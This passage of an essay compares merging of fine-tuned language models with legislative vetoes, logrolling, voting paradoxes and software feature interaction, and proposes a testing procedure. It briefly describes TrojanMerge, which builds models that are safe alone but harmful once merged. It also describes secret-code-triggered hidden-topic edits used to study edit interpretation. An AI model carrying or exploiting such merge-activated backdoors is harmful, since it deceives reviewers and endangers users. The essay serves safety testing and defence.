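Another of these merges shows why testing the ingredients is not enough. A 13-billion-weight chat model gave harmful answers to 28.25% of HarmBench requests, and a code model did so for 15.50%. The model made by merging them with task arithmetic gave harmful answers to 37.00%. If the limit had been 30%, both ingredients would have passed and the merged model would have failed. Ma and colleagues do not report the base model's score, so it is unclear whether the edits interacted or the merge diluted the chat model's refusals, but testing the merged model would have caught the problem in either case.

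Testing every combination is impractical, though. Twenty edits make 190 pairs and 1,048,575 (2<sup>20</sup> − 1) non-empty combinations. If one evaluation takes ten minutes, the pairs take about 32 hours and the full set takes about 20 years. If each edit can be off, at half strength or at full strength, the number of possible settings rises to about 3.5 billion.

Testing pairs does not cover larger groups either. In the earlier refusal example, suppose the base model's total is 5 and each of three edits lowers it by 2. The total is 3 with one edit and 1 with two, so the model refuses in every test of a single edit or a pair. With all three edits, the total is −1 and the model answers.

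These large numbers matter a great deal to a service that lets users switch adapters on and off, because each user may create a model that nobody has run before. A developer who releases one fixed combination is less affected, since there is only one final model to test.

Even a single model accepts far more prompts than anyone can try. If a model gives no harmful answers to 400 randomly chosen requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce 7,500 harmful answers. The calculation assumes that users make the same kinds of requests as the testers, but people trying to get around the model's refusals will not.

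### Predicting which models will merge well

If engineers could predict which edits clash, they could concentrate their tests there. Song and Zheng describe an established measure called the loss barrier. The engineer mixes two models in different proportions, takes the highest loss among the mixtures, and subtracts the loss of the worse original. If the originals have losses of 0.2 and 0.3 and the worst mixture has 0.9, the barrier is 0.6. Lower barriers are associated with better merges, but measuring one requires making and testing the mixtures.

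Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried in *Demystifying Mergeability* to predict the outcome of a merge in advance. They took 20 versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned on a different image task, and merged all 190 pairs by five methods. They calculated 28 measures for each pair before merging and fitted a weighted sum of them to the share of accuracy the merge kept. To check the formula, they left out one task at a time and predicted the results for pairs that included it.

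The average correlation between prediction and result ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the version of CLIP. Squaring the correlations suggests that the formula accounts for roughly 20% to 49% of the variation. The most useful measures compared gradients, the directions in which each task's loss pushes the weights. The angle and distance between the edits added little, which fits the weak record of orthogonality. Zhou and colleagues call similar gradients a necessary condition for a good merge, but correlations of this size cannot establish that.

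Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, studied instead what makes a single edit survive merging. They trained separate adapters to correct a small Llama model's wrong answers to 639 questions, then merged each adapter repeatedly with random groups of the others. A correction survived more often if the right answer had already been close to the model's first choice. The size of the adapter's change correlated only weakly with survival (rank correlation about 0.1).

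Rahamim and colleagues conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the edit itself, not on its partners. They base this on adapters that had never failed, which kept surviving in whichever group they joined. But these adapters are the least likely to reveal an effect of partners. Zhou and colleagues found that the partner and the merging method both mattered, and whole image tasks probably conflict more than corrections to unrelated facts.

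*SimMerge* (2026) describes a more practical tool, a predictor trained on the results of many two-model merges. It uses measures of similarity to choose a merging method for a new pair of models without trying every method. It estimates performance on a given task, with the two models mixed equally.

These predictions all concern accuracy, loss or task performance, not whether a merged model will refuse harmful requests. The eight correct predictions by Zhu and colleagues concerned interactions in next-word probabilities, which don't measure harm either. A tool like SimMerge could in principle predict refusal, but someone would first have to merge many models and record how often each one refuses. For now, such predictions can help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too weak to justify skipping the test of the final model.

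### A practical procedure

A developer with a limited budget could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the measures and pass marks before merging, and use the same ones throughout.
2. Test the base model.
3. Test each edit alone on the base model, at the strength it will have in the merge.
4. Test the pairs most likely to clash.
5. Test the final model in the form that users will receive, including any compression.
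6. Test the final model again after any change, such as a new edit, a different strength, another order of corrections or a new compression method.

With 20 edits and ten chosen pairs, this means testing 32 models. If the budget allows testing only one model, it should be the final one, because people will use it. The other tests help show whether a failure is inherited or comes from dilution or interaction.

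The measures should include the skills the developer wants, refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless ones. Without the last measure, a model that refuses everything would look perfect. The measures should also include long, freely written answers, because a multiple-choice test can completely miss repetition. Lin and colleagues found repetition in merged models, at rates close to 100% with some methods.

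A developer choosing which pairs of edits to test could start with those whose gradients differ most. Any edit that supports refusal is also worth testing with the largest of the other edits, since a large edit can dominate a merge. So are pairs of edits trained on similar doubtful material, because their side effects can add up, as they did with the medical and financial advice. The developer should use some harmful requests only for the final check. If all of them are used in tuning, the developer may pick merging settings that happen to suit the test.

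### Who has to do the testing

Whoever makes the final combination is best placed to test it. Someone who publishes an adapter can test it on its base model but cannot know what others will add. They can still help by stating the exact base model, the intended strength and the adapter's scores on standard safety tests. A service that lets users combine adapters could offer only combinations it has tested, or run a short test before each new combination goes live.

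The law may not require any of this. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's duties under the European Union's AI Act. Under their main criterion, a modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Courts may interpret the Act differently.

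Merging adds very little to that total. Adding two edits to a model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 billion additions, while training a model of that size typically takes more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Even if the fine-tuning behind the edits is counted, the total will usually be far below a third. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of how much a merge changes a model's behaviour. Merging the chat and code models took almost no computation, but the merged model gave harmful answers to nearly nine more requests in every hundred than the worse of those two models.

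## Is the veto a good comparison?

The best argument for the comparison is that the effect of a word or a weight depends on what surrounds it. In the invented bill, the governor's cuts turned "fund schools" from something a board might study into something a department had to do. In the two-weight network, changing u has no effect until v changes too. Someone who approves a clause in one bill, or an edit on one base model, has approved it only in that setting.

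The routine checks are also similar. Wisconsin's courts ask whether the text left after a veto is a complete and workable law, and engineers check whether a merged model still writes fluently and does its intended tasks. A law or a model can pass these checks and still do something nobody approved.

Against this, the two practices differ in intent, legibility, operation and authority.

### Intent

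Doyle wrote his sentence deliberately, while most engineers who merge models want no new behaviour. The veto is therefore a poor guide to new behaviour that arises by accident. Nearly all of the 8,191 texts that a governor could make from the invented bill are gibberish, so striking words at random would rarely create a new duty.

Some people do want a merged model to be harmful, though. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes TrojanMerge, a way to build models that are safe individually but harmful once merged. The merged models gave harmful answers up to 85.4% of the time. Even then, the attacker only designs the parts and an unsuspecting engineer merges them, whereas the Wisconsin governor both designed the new sentence and made the cuts.

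### Legibility

Anyone could work out what Evers had done by reading "2023–2425" in the school law, but nobody can tell from a model's billions of weights that it will praise dictators. This is the most serious difference for safety, because an unintended behaviour may go unnoticed until someone happens to type a prompt that triggers it.

Laws can be obscure too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 1988 that its test of a veto was "not one of grammar". Champagne and colleagues conclude that a vague law left by a veto can still count as complete and workable.

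Researchers have also begun to analyse edits without running the model. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter's weights to predict what the adapter does and how well it performs. One obstacle is that different pairs of factors can produce the same adapter. For example, B = (2, 1) with A = (1, 3) makes the same change as B = (4, 2) with A = (0.5, 1.5). *W2T* therefore converts every adapter to a standard form first.

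Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes an edited model describe its own edit. They created 4,760 small edits, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these edits and tested it on the other 100. Its guesses at the hidden topic averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.38 from asking the edited models 20 ordinary questions without the code. The adapter also did well with a kind of trigger absent from its training. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa.

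Other methods compare an edited model with its base while both are running. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words the edit made more or less likely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds clues to what the fine-tuning was about in the models' internal numbers, even on the first few word fragments of random text.

Accurate descriptions of two separate edits could miss a behaviour that arises only when the edits are combined, just as summaries of the four original transport provisions would not have mentioned $427 million. An engineer could apply some of these methods to the merged model rather than to each edit, but the describing adapter worked only on the kind of change it had learned to describe, and a merge may produce an unexpected change of another kind.

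### Operation

Unlike the veto, which mostly deletes text, most merging methods add changes together. When two edits change the same weight, the merged weight can have a value that neither model had, but a governor can't average words such as "may" and "shall". TIES and DARE delete some changes, then add or average the rest.

Governors are not limited to deletion either, since they may write in smaller appropriations.

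More importantly, both operations can use only the material they are given. A governor who strikes words from a bill cannot add one that it lacks. An engineer who merges two edits by choosing a strength for each can produce only their weighted sums. Zhou and Rodolà measured this limit for the adapters that extract secret words. The closest weighted sum of the two single-task edits accounted for only 37% of the jointly trained edit's squared length on one model and 30% on another. Choosing separate strengths for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. As they gradually added back the missing part, success on the first model rose almost linearly.

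Limited material can still give surprising results, as Doyle's transfer and the two-weight network both show.

### Authority

In Wisconsin, the main complaint was that the legislature had not agreed to the resulting laws. A legislator could support Doyle's spending on schools and still object to how it became law. The campaign-fund veto that the court upheld in 1978 even enacted a policy that, according to Champagne and colleagues, the legislature had expressly rejected.

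People mostly complain about what a model does. If a merged model unexpectedly answers a finance question correctly, nobody is wronged. But if a model explains how to make a weapon, it hardly helps that a company's managers properly approved its release. The remedies also differ, since the legislature can restore its own text by a two-thirds vote, whatever that text does, but a vote can't make a harmful model safe.

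Consent still matters to some extent. Companies review models before releasing them, and customers rely on those reviews. If a company reviews two models and then releases an untested merge of them, its customers get a model that the reviews did not cover. They could reasonably object even if the merge turned out to be harmless.

### Logrolling

The partial veto was meant to control logrolling, an older way of combining measures. In 1940 the Wisconsin Supreme Court described logrolling as jumbling unrelated subjects together in one act, so that minorities with different interests could pass what none of them could pass alone.

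Suppose three districts vote on two projects. Each project brings its home district a benefit of 5 and costs every district 2. If the districts vote on the projects separately, each fails by two votes to one, because only its home district gains. If one bill contains both projects, the two home districts each gain 5 − 4 = 1 and the third loses 4. The bill passes by two votes to one, although the three districts together lose 2.

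Logrolling is a good comparison for inherited effects because a logrolled package contains both projects whole, much as task arithmetic adds whole edits. An engineer who adds an adapter for its medical knowledge may also get its bad habits, and a good average score for the merged model can hide them.

The remedy is similar too. Most states let the governor strike one item from a spending bill, and an engineer who has kept the edits can remove one from a sum:

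> (θ + Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>) − Δ<sub>2</sub> = θ + Δ<sub>1</sub>

With TIES, the engineer would have to redo the merge, because each edit affects which parts of the others survive.

Logrolling does not explain interactions, however. Each project does the same thing in the package as it would alone, and legislators can read the package before they vote.

### The paradox of multiple elections

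Voting can also produce a result that nobody chose and nobody designed. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied votes on several questions at once. Suppose three people each answer yes (Y) or no (N) to three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Y | Y | N |
| Voter 2 | Y | N | Y |
| Voter 3 | N | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y |

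Each question passes by two votes to one, so the result is YYY, which no voter chose. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker call the support for such a result incoherent, because it comes from people who backed most of its parts but not the whole.

Merging can do the same. If we write each yes as 1 and each no as −1, the voters' answers become three edits to three weights. Adding the edits gives (1, 1, 1), which matches none of them. TIES gives the same result if it trims nothing, because it also uses a vote to choose the sign of the change to each weight.

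Merging can also reverse an output on which all three edited models agree. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by the three weights in turn, and all three are 0 in the base model. Each edit alone gives −x, because 1 × 1 × −1 = −1, but the merged model gives +x. Averaging the edits also gives a positive output, x/27.

The paradox occurs in real elections. In November 1990, about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County faced 28 statewide propositions, and none of them voted for the winning side on all 28. That is less surprising given that there were 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 268 million, possible combinations of yes and no votes. Three of the propositions, all on borrowing for environmental projects, are a fairer test. The winning combination was YNY, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted YYY and 25% NNN.

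This comparison answers the objection about intent, because a fixed counting rule is enough to produce a surprising result. It also shows why an unexpected result need not be bad. Brams and colleagues point out that a combination nobody voted for may still be acceptable to many voters. They suggest letting people vote on whole combinations or rank them, but this becomes impractical when there are many questions, much as testing every combination becomes impractical when there are many edits.

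The paradox fits best when edits make conflicting changes to the same weights. It does not describe the two-weight network, because each edit there changes a different weight.

### Features that fail together

Software engineers have long dealt with changes that work alone but go wrong together. In telephone systems, they call this the feature interaction problem. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes such a system as B + F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub> + …, where B is the basic service and each F is an optional feature. This resembles θ + Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>, but Zave's plus sign means joining features by some rule instead of adding numbers.

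One of Zave's cases involves call blocking and voice mail. Call blocking keeps the phone silent when an unwelcome person rings, while the caller hears it ringing as usual. Voice mail takes a message when nobody answers. Suppose Carol is at home and answers every call she hears:

| Features | What happens when the unwelcome person rings | Messages left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Carol answers | 0 |
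| Call blocking | The caller hears ringing and gives up | 0 |
| Voice mail | Carol answers | 0 |
| Both | The phone stays silent, and voice mail takes the unanswered call | 1 |

The four-model formula gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Both features work as intended, and testing either one alone would not have produced the message.

Zave also stresses that some feature interactions are helpful and that whether an interaction is good depends on what people want. The same is true of merged models, as the finance question shows.

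The match with neural networks is close but incomplete, because a fine-tuned edit doesn't come with a list of rules that someone can read and change. A telephone engineer, by contrast, can find the rule that sends unanswered calls to voice mail and add an exception for blocked callers.

### A test for merging programs

*Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (Horwitz, Prins and Reps, 1989) describes a method for detecting many such conflicts in simple programs before anyone runs the merged program. It deals with the case where two programmers change separate copies of the same base program. Ordinary merging tools compare lines of text, so they can't guarantee how the merged program will behave. In one of the paper's examples, a standard tool returned one programmer's version and lost all of the other's changes.

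Their basic rule is that two versions interfere if, from some starting state, the base program and both versions would end with three different values for the same variable. No algorithm can check this exactly for every program, so they use a stricter test that can be carried out on the program's structure. It relies on slices. The slice for a value contains every statement that could affect it. The algorithm works as follows:

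1. Find the points in each new version whose slices differ from those in the base program.
2. Combine the slices for these changed points with the slices that are the same in all three programs.
3. Check that each changed point still has the same slice in the combination as in the version it came from.
4. Rebuild a working program from the combination, or report interference if this is impossible.

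Their main example is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and gets 55. One programmer adds a line that computes the mean, 55/10 = 5.5. Another adds a line that multiplies the numbers together. These changes do not interfere, and the merged program computes the sum, the mean and the product correctly.

Suppose instead that the second programmer adds an instruction inside the loop that increases the running sum by 1 whenever it is above 5. The sum then ends at 63. A program with both changes would give a mean of 6.3, which neither programmer's version produces. The algorithm rejects this merge because the slice for the mean now contains an extra instruction.

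When a merge does pass, Horwitz and colleagues guarantee the following for every starting state on which all three original programs finish:

- The merged program also finishes.
- If a version ends with a different value for a variable than the base program does, the merged program ends with that version's value.
- If all three programs end with the same value for a variable, so does the merged program.

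If each version gives the right values, the merged program does too, and no further tests are needed. A dependable rule like this would make the weak claim false.

Even so, the guarantee covers one variable at a time. Suppose one programmer's change turns on a heater and another's closes a vent, and each change is safe alone. The changes affect separate variables, so the algorithm finds no interference and produces a program that runs the heater with the vent closed. Neither programmer chose that combination, just as voters in the paradox of multiple elections can support each winning answer without any of them choosing the whole set.

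The method handles only a very simple programming language, with assignments, conditions and loops, and it can reject harmless changes. *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations* describes a case where one programmer changes how a value is calculated without changing the value, while another adds code that uses it. The original algorithm reports interference, although the merge would be safe.

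### Why neural networks have no equivalent

The method works for programs because a slice can leave out most of the program. In an ordinary language model, nearly every weight can affect nearly every output, so each slice would contain almost the whole network. Almost any two edits would appear to interfere, so the test would reject useful merges along with dangerous ones.

The nearest equivalent for networks is weight disentanglement, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined as each edit affecting only its own task. This is close to what Horwitz and colleagues guarantee for programs, but researchers usually have to measure it on examples, by counting how often the merged network's output differs from that of a network with only the relevant edit. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* reports a rate close to zero for its own method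 when both edits have the same strength. But even a rate of zero would cover only the examples tested, and the measure leaves out inputs from other tasks, such as harmful requests. Liu and colleagues proved a condition that does not rely on such tests, but they say models rarely meet it in practice.

Networks with fewer connections may eventually allow something closer to slicing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. The researchers found small circuits inside these models that handled specific tasks. A model kept its performance on a task when they replaced the output of each unit outside the circuit with that unit's average, but did much worse when they deleted the circuit's few units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations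 for up to 20–30% of the influential nonzero weights in such models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones.

These circuits still provide a weaker guarantee than slices. The researchers tested them by average performance on chosen tasks, so a weight outside a circuit could matter for an unusual input.

### Which comparison fits which behaviour

Each comparison suits a different kind of unintended behaviour:

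| Behaviour of the combined model | Closest comparison | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| An inherited effect | Logrolling | A whole component brings its faults with it |
| Dilution | A governor writing in a smaller appropriation | Something wanted remains but with less behind it |
| An interaction between edits to the same weights | The paradox of multiple elections | Settling each part separately gives a whole that nobody chose |
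| An interaction between edits to different weights | Feature interaction | One change alters what another does |
| Cross products from merging adapter factors | The Frankenstein veto | Pieces of separate originals form something new |
| Harm that an attacker planned for the merge | The Frankenstein veto | Someone designed the result in advance |

Feature interaction is the most useful comparison for most engineers. It involves working parts and no hostile designer, and it prompts engineers to ask which changes could affect one another. The veto is a better warning for anyone who merges models from strangers, because someone may have planned what those parts will do together.
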